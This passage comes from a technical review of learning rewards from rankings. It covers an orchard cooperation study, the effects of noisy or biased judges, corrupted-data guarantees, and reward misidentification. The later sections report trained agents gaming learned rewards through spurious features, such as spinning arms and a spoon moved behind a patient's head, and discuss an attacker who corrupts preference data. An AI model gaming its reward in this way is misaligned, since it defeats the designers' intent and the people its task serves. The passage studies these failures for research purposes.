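|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

The difference in resilience between the hybrid and PPO agents was not statistically significant. Scores varied so much from run to run that a good chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require roughly 500 runs of each kind, instead of 50. The hybrid agents did eat 37% more apples and last 33% longer than the PPO agents, and both differences were significant.

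The hybrid agents ate more apples than the PPO agents mainly because their orchard lasted longer. Dividing the average harvest by the average run length gives similar rates for both, about 11.9 apples per 1,000 steps for the hybrid agents and 11.5 for the PPO agents. Random agents ate about 19.1 per 1,000 steps but exhausted the apples every time. The learned reward therefore seems to have helped by preventing collapse, with little effect on how quickly the agents harvested while apples remained.

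### The question of circularity

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the resilience score to rank the recordings, to help select the winning configuration and then to measure success. They argue that this is not directly circular, because the agents never receive the score during training. The agents receive only the learned reward, which depends on the current state and not on the whole run.

The reply is correct but limited. Agents cannot directly exploit a formula that is not used in their training. Information could also have been lost between the score and the reward, or between the reward and the behaviour, so a high final score is evidence that enough of it was preserved.

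But this is not evidence that the score measures cooperative value. Suppose the researchers had ranked the runs by how long the agents spent in the left half of the orchard. Agents trained on the fitted reward would probably have spent more time there and so passed a test that used the same criterion. The new disruptions test whether the behaviour carries over to other conditions, but the researchers still measure that behaviour with the same score.

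Harvest and survival are better evidence, although they are not fully independent. The score includes both apples eaten and apples remaining, the total reward and the last-apple count helped choose the winner, and the hybrid agents were rewarded for eating. But the PPO agents were rewarded only for eating and still ate less. One can think that a group with more food and a surviving orchard is usually better off without accepting the resilience score.

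### The missing controls

The hybrid agents differed from the PPO agents in several ways. They had a shared reward, features chosen by people who knew the orchard, weights fitted to a ranking, and the benefit of a search over 27 configurations. The main results do not show which of these produced the gain.

A simple control would be to shuffle the resilience scores among the 500 runs, refit the reward and train new agents. The ranking would then contain no information, but everything else would stay the same. The designer should repeat the whole search with the shuffled scores, because trying 27 configurations may turn up a good reward by luck. If the new agents avoided collapse almost as often as the original ones, the ranking would explain little of the original agents' success.

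Another control would keep the hand-made features but not fit their weights to the ranking. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues say that the features do not automatically lead to suitable behaviour without the ranking. This is plausible, since a weight with the wrong sign could drive agents away from the apples. Random weights would test the claim. A tougher comparison would use equal weights with signs chosen by common sense, positive for nearby apples and negative for crowding. If these worked as well as the fitted weights, the designer would not need the ranking.

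The study also needs to compare resilience with another ranking criterion. The same runs could be ranked by total harvest or by how long the apples lasted, and neither ranking requires a reference curve. A useful first step would be to check how similar the rankings are. If ranking the random runs by harvest gives almost the same order as ranking them by resilience, training on them cannot distinguish the two criteria, and the hybrid agents' success does not support resilience over harvest.

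Finally, the designer could reverse a known share of the comparisons, say 10%, 20% and 30%, and train new agents each time. The orchard study's rankings came from a computed score and had no noise, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with a judge who makes mistakes.

### Where other studies get their rankings

Other multi-agent experiments fill some of these gaps. *MA-TREX* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended T-REX to teams. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and to control simulated robots. Mu and colleagues gave each agent its own judge, and Liu and colleagues trained pairs of language models. The source of the ranking and the final test determine what each study can show.

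| Study | What supplied the ranking | What judged the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Resilience score | Resilience, harvest and survival |
| Huang and colleagues | Labels for runs by partly trained agents | The task's true reward |
| Bui and colleagues | Quality of the dataset, or GPT-4o | Battles won, or the task's reward |
| Mu and colleagues | Hand-written rules for each role | The task's true reward |
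| Liu and colleagues | The task's true reward | Measures of task success |

T-REX, the single-agent method, builds on Brown and colleagues' observation that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal. Unranked demonstrations therefore cannot rule out this reward, but a single pair with a clear order can. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to joint behaviour by fitting one team reward to the state of the whole group. They then collected new runs from the trained agents, ranked them and fitted the reward again, using a third as many new runs as in the first round. Within three rounds, their agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

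The orchard study ranked only random runs and did not update the ranking after training. Adding runs by trained agents would improve coverage, but it would not necessarily prevent overcautious behaviour. The overcautious agents' runs scored high on resilience, so they would rank near the top and could reinforce the same behaviour. Repeating the ranking and training helps when the learned reward doesn't match the ranking criterion, but not when the criterion itself is wrong.

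Bui and colleagues come closest to comparing different sources of rankings. They wrote that no human-labelled preference data existed for groups of agents, so they labelled 2,000 pairs of runs for each StarCraft task in two ways. The first method ranked runs by the quality of the dataset they came from, so a run by an expert team outranked a run by a poor team whatever happened in either. In the second, they had GPT-4o compare the runs using details such as the units' health and positions.

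Averaged over 19 tasks, the method won 35.1% of battles with the dataset labels and 38.5% with the GPT-4o labels, and it did better with the GPT-4o labels in 18 of the 19 tasks. Agents that only imitated the preferred runs did better with the GPT-4o labels in every task. This suggests that GPT-4o identified better runs, perhaps because it compared what happened in them.

The same results cast some doubt on learning a separate reward. O-MAPL skips that step and directly learns the long-run value of each joint action. Bui and colleagues compared it with a two-stage method that fits a reward first and then trains on it. With dataset labels, the two-stage method won an average of 24.4% of battles, while simple imitation won 25.8%. With GPT-4o labels, the two-stage method won 29.5% and imitation won 29.9%. However, these agents learned only from existing recordings, and a learned reward may be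 more useful when agents can practise, as they could in the orchard.

### Losses with error-free rankings

Liu and colleagues ranked pairs of runs by a known reward and also trained teams directly on that reward. Both methods used the same criterion and the rankings had no noise, so the comparison shows how much performance is lost by learning from rankings instead of the reward. The results are for pairs of models that worked without communicating.

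| Task and measure | Trained on the true reward | Trained on a reward learned from rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: quality score | 93.5 | 86.3 |
| Programs: passed tests | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Function calls: correct | 43.8% | 22.7% |
| Travel plans: met common-sense constraints | 76.2% | 70.5% |

The loss was modest in three tasks, but success fell by half in the task where two models had to divide a request into function calls. Even an accurate ranking by the right criterion therefore does not guarantee good agents.

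The teams did much better when the researchers collected comparisons during training instead of all beforehand. With 80 pairs collected before training, the teams got 7.5% of the function-calling requests right. Collecting the same number in four rounds, as the agents improved, raised this to 14.8%. Giving less weight to the older rounds raised it further to 22.7%, the result in the table. The early runs probably covered too few of the situations that the agents reached as they improved.

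Using better opponents did not reliably improve the comparisons. When Liu and colleagues compared the teams' summaries with those of models four times as large, the quality score fell from 86.3 to 66.5. They suggest that the smaller models could not reproduce the behaviour that won the comparisons. This is a reason for designers to include good runs that the agents can reproduce, as well as excellent ones.

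### Separate judges for separate agents

Mu and colleagues used hand-written rules to rank each agent's behaviour separately. One of their tasks was a simulated phone factory in which three agents ran successive stages of production. The true team reward gave 0.5 points for each finished phone and subtracted 1 point for each item that overflowed a stage's storage and 0.02 points per unit of energy. The rule for the last agent was based on finished phones and overflow at its own stage. The rules for the earlier agents also included overflow at the next stage and energy costs.

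Agents trained on these rankings did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that comparisons can convey such a rule, but it doesn't show that the designer can avoid writing one, because someone still had to write a scoring rule for each role, using much the same factors as the team reward.

Mu and colleagues' method also outperformed methods that use one ranking for the whole team. In that comparison, the team-level methods received a random label whenever the individual agents' preferences conflicted, to imitate an overloaded human judge. This added noise to the rankings exactly where one agent's gain had to be weighed against another's loss. A real judge might find those cases difficult without choosing at random, so the size of the advantage depends on how realistic the random labels are.

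The theory behind the method also assumes that such conflicts are limited. When an agent's judge prefers a change in that agent's behaviour, the agent must gain more than all the others lose together. Grabbing apples can violate this assumption if the judge considers only the agent's own harvest. In the earlier example of two harvesters, an agent that grabs while the other holds back raises its own harvest from 5 to 8, but the other's falls from 5 to 0. A judge could avoid the problem by considering the whole group, but would then have to decide what is good for the group.

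### What a task score can measure

In a StarCraft battle the whole team wins or loses, and in the phone factory all agents share one reward. Cooperative value and task score are the same in these tasks because the designer defined them that way. Such experiments can test whether a ranking leads to good joint behaviour, but they cannot reveal the kind of criterion error seen in the orchard, where preserving apples did not mean feeding the agents. Bui and colleagues say that settings mixing cooperation and competition would require different methods.

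A high task score need not come from cooperation either. In the function-calling task of Liu and colleagues, a single model about as large as a whole team answered 56.3% of requests correctly after ordinary reinforcement learning, more than any of the teams. The teams' advantage was that each member made fewer calls, about one in most cases compared with 2.5 for the single model. Whether teamwork was worthwhile therefore depends on how much the designer values speed and low cost.

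In the programming task, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main program. Liu and colleagues measured collaboration separately, by counting how often the main program used the helper. Teams trained on the learned reward used it in 40.2% of cases, compared with 37.9% for teams trained on the true reward, but fewer of the learned-reward teams' programs passed the tests. Neither figure fully measures cooperation, since a program can call a helper it does not need, or pass every test without using the other model's work.

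## Experiments with errors in the ranking

The orchard study ranked its runs by a formula, and Liu and colleagues ranked theirs by a known reward, so neither shows what happens when a judge misorders some pairs. Theory and experiments suggest that the damage depends more on which pairs are wrong than on how many.

### Random flips

Suppose a judge would put run A above run B with probability $P$, and an unrelated slip then reverses each answer with probability $e$. The recorded answer favours A if the judge chose A and no slip occurred, or if the judge chose B and a slip did occur:

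$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=(1-2e)P+e.$$

If a fraction $e$ of answers flip, the probability $P$ that one run is preferred to another becomes $P'$, where $P'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(P-\tfrac12)$. For example, flipping 10% of answers changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.82. The favoured run stays favoured as long as fewer than half the answers flip. With many runs, flips pull each run's expected number of wins towards the average by the same proportion, so the Bradley–Terry rule still returns the same order, provided that every pair is equally common and the reward can take any value.

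The inferred gaps between runs do change, and the large ones shrink most:

| Chance that A ranks higher | True gap in reward | Chance after 10% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

No pair can show a gap above 2.20, because even a certain answer comes out wrong 10% of the time.

This uneven shrinking can change what agents learn. Suppose a collapse is worth 0, a middling run 4 and a good run 5. A cautious policy always leads to the middling run, while a bold one leads to the good run 75% of the time and otherwise to a collapse. The cautious policy is better because it earns 4, while the bold one averages 3.75. If 10% of comparisons are flipped at random, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of the three runs gives them values of about 0, 1.81 and 2.46. The runs are still in the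 correct order, but the bold policy now scores higher, with an average of 1.85 compared with 1.81 for the cautious one.

A designer who knows the flip rate can undo this effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward. If $L$ is the loss for the recorded answer and $\bar L$ the loss for the opposite answer, the corrected loss is

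$$\frac{(1-e)L-e\bar L}{1-2e}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over flips, equals the loss on the original answers. The same correction works for a Bradley–Terry reward if the value of $e$ is right and every pair has the same flip rate.

Flips also make comparisons less informative. For close pairs, a designer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to reach the same certainty, or about 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the answers contain no information and the correction divides by zero.

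### Flips that depend on the runs

More data does not help if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the criterion is the total harvest, and the judge compares run X, where the two agents eat 4 and 10 apples, with run Y, where each eats 6. X has the higher total, and without bias the judge would choose it 90% of the time. But sympathy for agent 1 confuses the judge, who reverses 80% of all answers on pairs where the run with the larger harvest leaves agent 1 hungrier. The formula then gives

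$$P'=(1-1.6)\times 0.9+0.8=0.26.$$

The learned reward ranks Y higher, and more comparisons only make that result more certain. If one pair in eight is of this kind and the judge makes no other mistakes, the overall flip rate is 10%, the same as in the random case. A designer therefore can't tell from the average error rate whether the ranking is safe to use. The designer also can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the judge is making mistakes or correctly applying a different criterion.

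Uneven errors can do harm even when no pair has a flip rate above 50%. Suppose a larger harvest adds 2.2 to a run's true reward and a full tree at the end adds 3. The judge assesses harvests accurately but gets 40% of the comparisons between full and empty trees wrong. If each recorded pair differs in only one of these respects, the fit gives 2.2 for the harvest and 0.37 for the tree. The learned reward still puts each recorded pair in the right order. But in a new choice between a larger harvest and a full tree, the learned reward is 1.8 higher for the harvest, although the true reward is 0.8 higher for the tree. Recording some direct comparisons between the two would expose the conflict.

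A noisy score produces yet another pattern. If each run's measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. For a true gap of 0.05, the chance of the wrong order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}}\right)\approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance falls to 24% for a gap of 0.1 and 8% for a gap of 0.2. Averaging five measurements of each run reduces the 36% to 21%, and averaging 25 reduces it to 4%.

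These errors mostly affect pairs where a mistake matters little, but the fitting rule can make them matter more. With a fixed margin, the learned reward must separate two nearly equal runs in the wrong order by as much as it separates any other pair. If the margin instead equals the difference in their scores, the required separation is very small.

The orchard study avoided this problem by ranking runs, whose scores a program can compute exactly. A designer who wants to rank policies does face it, because one run is a noisy measurement of a policy. In the four-agent experiment, the hybrid agents had higher average resilience than the PPO agents, but if the scores were roughly normal, comparing a single run of each would rank the PPO agents higher about 45% of the time.

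### Neighbour swaps and crowd workers

In an early test of ranking errors in 2019, Brown and colleagues sorted nine recordings of a simulated hopping robot by true reward, then repeatedly swapped neighbours in the list. Their method, T-REX, tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly five of the 36.

Swapping neighbours is a mild form of noise. Each swap reverses exactly one pair, and at first the two runs are always adjacent in quality. Putting the worst run above the best takes many swaps, whereas one random flip can do it. The errors are therefore more like those of the noisy score than those of a careless judge. The result also comes from a single task.

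Brown and colleagues also used human judgments. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk watched pairs of recordings from eight Atari games, with a short description of each game's goal, and chose the better recording in each pair. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or most workers were unsure.

| Game | Correct pairs | Best recording | Agent trained on crowd ranking | Agent trained on true ranking |
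|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |

The paper's main text gives the accuracy range as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro. Agents trained on the crowd rankings beat the best recording in five of the eight games, while those trained on the true rankings did so in seven. Neither group beat the best recording in Hero, so ranking errors can explain only the failures in Pong and Enduro.

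Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to success. The method worked on Beam Rider with 63% of pairs ranked correctly but failed on Pong with 80%. Chance may have contributed, since each result is the best of three training runs, but we would also expect this pattern if the type of error matters more than the number of errors.

Voting did not make the less accurate rankings reliable. If six workers each had a 55% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, the accuracy seen in Beam Rider. The workers therefore either were barely better than chance or tended to make the same mistakes, which voting does not correct.

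### Rankings without a judge

Brown and colleagues also ranked recordings by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. On most of their robot tasks, this ranking worked about as well as the true one.

The follow-up method, D-REX, deliberately creates differences in quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a policy to copy a demonstrator, then made the copy take random actions with a chosen probability. They recorded it at several levels of randomness and ranked recordings with less randomness higher. For the robot tasks, they used 20 levels with five recordings each. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs.

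The ranking relies on the assumption that more randomness makes behaviour worse. The researchers checked this on their tasks, and performance fell almost steadily as randomness increased. In every Atari game except Pong, their learned rewards also beat a simple bonus for staying alive, so the rewards captured more than a preference for long games.

In a social dilemma, the assumption can be backwards. At the low point of training in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, agents harvested less than they had when moving at random. Making those agents more random would have increased the harvest, so D-REX would have ranked the recordings in roughly the reverse of the correct order. Ranking by training time would have failed in the same way while the harvest was falling. Neither method is safe in an orchard unless the designer first checks that skilled individual harvesting also helps the group.

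### Simulated judges

Crowd studies are slow and hard to repeat, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated judges with specific faults. Each one starts from a known reward $r$ and chooses segment $i$ over segment $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta G_i}}{e^{\beta G_i}+e^{\beta G_j}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^i,a_t^i).$$

$H$ is the length of the segments. A large $\beta$ makes the judge consistent, and $\beta=0$ makes it choose between the two segments with equal probability. With $\gamma$ below 1, the judge gives more weight to the end of the segment. At the study's value of 0.9, an event 20 steps before the end has 12% of its normal weight, so the judge could easily overlook an early raid on the orchard. Other versions of the judge flip 10% of answers, call close pairs equal, or skip pairs where neither segment is good.

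Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both methods did fairly well with judges that gave correct answers, called close pairs equal or skipped poor ones, but often did badly with judges that gave wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, equal and skipped answers led to better results than perfect ones. Letting judges abstain may therefore work better than forcing them to choose.

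The poor results with 10% flips are compatible with the derivation above, in which the order survives, because the derivation assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact fit. In practice, a neural network trained on a few hundred or thousand comparisons can memorise the wrong ones. The agent also trains on the reward while it is still inaccurate, and its behaviour determines which comparisons the judge sees next.

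With more data, much higher error rates can do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, with answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry rule. About 34% of the answers differed from those of an error-free judge, but the scaling trend found with error-free answers persisted and was only slightly less clean. Most errors of this kind occur on pairs with similar rewards.

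### Filtering out wrong answers

Since 2021, researchers have developed methods for finding the wrong answers. Many rely on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before memorising exceptions. An answer is therefore more likely to be wrong if a partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to PEBBLE, one of the two methods tested with the simulated judges. RIME keeps an answer if the current reward model gives it a high enough probability, and the threshold is lenient early in training. If the probability is below one in 1,000, RIME reverses the answer. It also gives the reward model some initial training without a judge, because a filter based on a poor model would throw away good answers.

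With 30% of answers flipped at random, RIME raised the success rate on a button-pressing task from 22% to 80%, and on a hammering task from 9% to 59%. It still needed more comparisons as errors became more common:

| Task | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 30% flipped, twice the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot: reward | 909 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot: reward | 484 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press: success | 99.9% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

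By the earlier rule of thumb, going from 10% to 30% flips requires about four times as many comparisons, so it makes sense that doubling the comparisons recovered only part of the loss.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to judge attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 answers disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet RIME learned to perform repeated backflips. If 40% of the answers had been reversed at random, all 100 would have contained about as much information as four accurate ones. The disagreements were therefore probably concentrated on pairs that were hard to judge, or reflected a reasonable idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula.

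*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an even higher rate in human judgments of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. In two datasets, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the task's reward. The paper treats this as noise and shows in a separate test that all methods do worse as random flips approach 50%. But random errors cannot push the rate above 50%, so unless the disagreement is a sampling accident, people were consistently judging something other than the task's reward, and filtering would not fix that.

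*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each on the comparisons that another of the three fits best. On robot-arm tasks, it reached success rates of up to 90% with 40% of the comparisons labelled incorrectly. It also used one to three expert demonstrations, so the comparisons were not its only source of information.

Such filters are risky when the errors follow a pattern. In the hunger example, 74% of the answers about X and Y are wrong. A model that has learned this pattern assigns a low probability to the correct answers, so a filter could remove them and strengthen the bias.

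### Errors that follow a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on such patterns in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the constant flip rate $e$ with a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that depends on the two trajectories. One version flips answers for trajectories that are similar step by step, as a tired judge might. Another flips answers for the pairs whose totals are closest under the current learned reward. A hybrid version combines both. The table shows the average final reward over five training runs on two simulated robots.

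| Which answers were wrong | Running robot, 10% | Running robot, 40% | Walking robot, 10% | Walking robot, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Similar trajectories | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Close learned rewards | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Hybrid | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

For the running robot, raising the rate of random errors from 10% to 40% cut performance by about half, while a 40% rate of errors on pairs with close learned rewards eliminated almost all performance. A plausible reason is that these pairs are the most informative for an uncertain model, and a filter would not flag wrong answers about them. Errors on similar trajectories did less harm, probably because their true rewards are similar.

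At a 10% error rate, patterned errors gave worse results than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered three robots and eight kinds of pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because results varied widely between training runs and all eight comparisons for a robot use the same random-error result. If that result was unusually good by chance, it could make every pattern look harmful. On the walking robot, half the patterns were no worse than random errors.

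Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on the walking robot and 56% on the four-legged one. They take this as a sign that filtering often fails to generalise. However, if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the running robot result suggests that the filter was a disadvantage.

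Errors by AI judges showed a similar pattern. The researchers had three models from the older Qwen 2.5 VL family compare images of a pole balanced on a cart. The smallest was wrong in 46% of pairs, but an agent trained on its answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with the same share of random errors. Most of its mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images. The middle-sized model was wrong in only 7% of pairs, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 with random errors. The larger models had only one training run each. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the models were wrong in 30% to 46% of pairs, and no agent learned to score reliably.

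Systematic errors can also have mild effects. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models for chatbots on graded judgments. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.3% with the original labels and between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematically shifted labels, presumably because a shifted judgment often still favours the same answer. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced accuracy to 75.7%.

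This suggests a more informative test for the orchard than flipping a fixed share of comparisons at random. The designer could flip 10% of the pairs in three separate experiments: at random, among runs with nearly equal scores, and among pairs where the better run leaves agent 1 hungrier. If only the last experiment produced agents that favour agent 1, the designer would know to check the judges for sympathy towards agent 1 rather than for carelessness. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons increased both the average shortfall and the spread of results, so each experiment would need many training runs.

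### Corrupted data with several agents

Designers rarely know what pattern the errors follow. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* therefore assumes the worst case, in which an attacker sees all the recordings and judgments and can change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them in any way. This assumption covers errors from both biased and careless judges.

Each comparison contains a separate answer for each agent. The method first fits each agent's reward with a procedure designed to tolerate corrupted comparisons. It then looks for policies with a small Nash gap, which is the total that agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs. With $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, and leaving out other factors, the guarantees are:

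| What the uncorrupted data cover | Limit on the Nash gap |
|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | about $n\varepsilon+n/\sqrt m$ |
| An equilibrium and every one-agent departure from it | about $n\sqrt\varepsilon+n/\sqrt m$ |

More comparisons shrink the term with $m$ but not the one with $\varepsilon$. This is the main difference from random flips, whose effect on the order disappears with enough data. Coverage matters more when corruption is rare. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 4% to 1% divides the corruption term by four under full coverage, but only by two under the weaker condition.

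The table leaves out large factors. Under the weaker condition, the corruption term also grows as the run length to the power 2.5, while the largest possible gap grows only in proportion to the length. For runs of 1,000 steps, as in the orchard, the guaranteed limit would be below the largest possible gap only if far fewer than one comparison in a million were corrupted. Under full coverage, the limit grows exponentially with the length. These are worst-case limits, and real results could be much better, but the paper leaves experiments for future work.

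The guarantees also require rewards and transitions to be linear in known features, and uncorrupted answers to follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Finding a Nash equilibrium is generally too slow, so the paper offers a faster method for a looser kind of equilibrium in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not ensure cooperation. In the example of the two harvesters, each gets 5 apples if both hold back and 2 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. When each agent's reward is its own harvest, the Nash gap is 6 if both hold back and 0 if both grab, so an algorithm that removed every effect of corruption would still lead the agents to grab.

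### Checking feedback against a known reward

*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a more practical approach to unreliable feedback for groups of agents. Three agents learned to make and deliver salads in a version of Overcooked. Up to five times during training, a person watched recordings and commented in ordinary language, and a language model turned the comments into extra rewards for particular agents. After each round, the system raised the weight of the newest extra reward if the agents' performance on the game's original reward had improved, and lowered it otherwise.

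In one hard version of the task, the system scored 102.7 when it adjusted the weights in this way and 68.7 when it did not. Wang and colleagues also proved that the gains from helpful comments accumulate, while unhelpful ones cause at most one limited loss. The proof assumes that training converges and that the system measures performance accurately.

To test bad feedback, the researchers told poorly coordinated agents that they had completed the task and had nothing to improve. These agents performed only slightly worse than agents trained without feedback. But this comment was useless rather than harmful. Telling all three agents to guard the tomatoes would have been a tougher test.

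The safeguard also depends on a known reward that defines success, and designers who use rankings usually don't have one. In the orchard, the designer could use total harvest and survival instead, and give less weight to any judge whose rankings made them worse. The weight given to each judge would then depend on those two measures, so any error in them would carry over into the learned reward.

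## Experiments in which accurate rankings yield a misleading reward

A learned reward can predict new rankings from the same source almost perfectly, yet agents trained on it may behave badly. Researchers call this reward misidentification. A feature that happens to accompany good behaviour in the recordings can cause it, even when the judge is careful and the criterion is good.

### From a small correlation to a bad policy

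Suppose a robot arm's task is to move its fingertip to a target. The true total reward is the arm's progress $p$, which ranges from 0 to 10 in the recorded runs. The arm's average speed $v$, which ranges from 0 to 2, doesn't affect the true reward but happens to be slightly higher in the better runs. The learned total reward is therefore $p+0.1v$.

On new recordings of the same kind, speed changes the total by at most 0.2, so the learned reward can rank two runs wrongly only when their progress is nearly equal. But training reinforces any behaviour that raises the learned total. An arm that ignores the target and spins at a speed of 200 gets a total of 20, while one that reaches the target at a normal speed gets at most 10.2. As the agent learns to spin, its learned reward rises and its true reward falls to 0.

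### Three robot tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned misleading rewards from accurate rankings in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They made recordings of mixed quality by having an expert policy take random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They then ranked every pair of 324 recordings by a known true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons without errors. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry rule, then trained new agents for a million steps with the network's output as the reward.

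| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Under the learned reward, the agents trained on it averaged a total of 45.0 in the reaching task, compared with 3.4 for the agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was also higher for the worse agents in the other two tasks, so their poor performance was not simply a failure to optimise it.

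The trained reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. High joint speeds were slightly more common in high-reward states of the recordings, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The learned reward correctly ranked a recorded run with a folded arm below a successful reach, but no recorded arm had spun nearly as fast as the trained one.

In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a distance penalty, $-|d|$, but the learned reward behaved more like $-d$. The two are identical in front of the face, where nearly all the recordings took place. At $d=-20$, however, $-|d|$ is −20 and $-d$ is +20.

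The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints.

More comparisons helped only in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Success in the scratching task never rose above about 1%. In the reaching task, increasing the pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 slightly improved held-out accuracy, but the trained agents' average true reward fell from −12 to −43. However, the two larger datasets gave a roughly correct reward for a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

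### What makes the failure more likely

Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds. This greatly improved performance in the reaching task, and performance fell almost linearly as they left more of these features in. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because there the network had used a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in the wrong form.

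Performance rose steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the most data. In the reaching task, it rose at first and then fell below the level of the smallest network.

The researchers also tested four types of imperfect judge from Lee and colleagues' study: one that followed the Bradley–Terry rule, one that gave less weight to early events, one that skipped poor pairs and one that reversed 10% of its answers. Success fell sharply while held-out accuracy stayed high. Held-out accuracy with the Bradley–Terry judge and the judge that skipped poor pairs was at least as high as with an error-free judge. The Bradley–Terry judge misordered fewer than 3% of pairs, yet adding more of its comparisons seemed to make the agents worse.

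The test with the largest effect hid from the reward network how much food reached the mouth and how much fell on the floor, which partly determine the true reward for feeding. When the network had this information, the trained robot succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 60% in the main experiment, probably because this test used a larger network. Without it, the robot succeeded only 4% of the time because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

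A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network did not learn this rule, even though it had all the measurements needed to work it out. Adding one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The held-out pairs came from separate recordings, but the researchers made these in the same way as the training recordings, so they contained the same misleading correlations. Accuracy on such pairs measures how well the reward ranks behaviour like that in the recordings, but an agent trained on the reward soon starts to behave differently.

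Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far the learned reward was from the true one. EPIC is a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that cannot affect which policy is best. Its value depends on which states the comparison covers.

| Learned reward | Distance on states like the recordings | Distance on states reached in training |
|---|---|---|
| From an error-free judge | 0.165 | 0.130 |
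| From a Bradley–Terry judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

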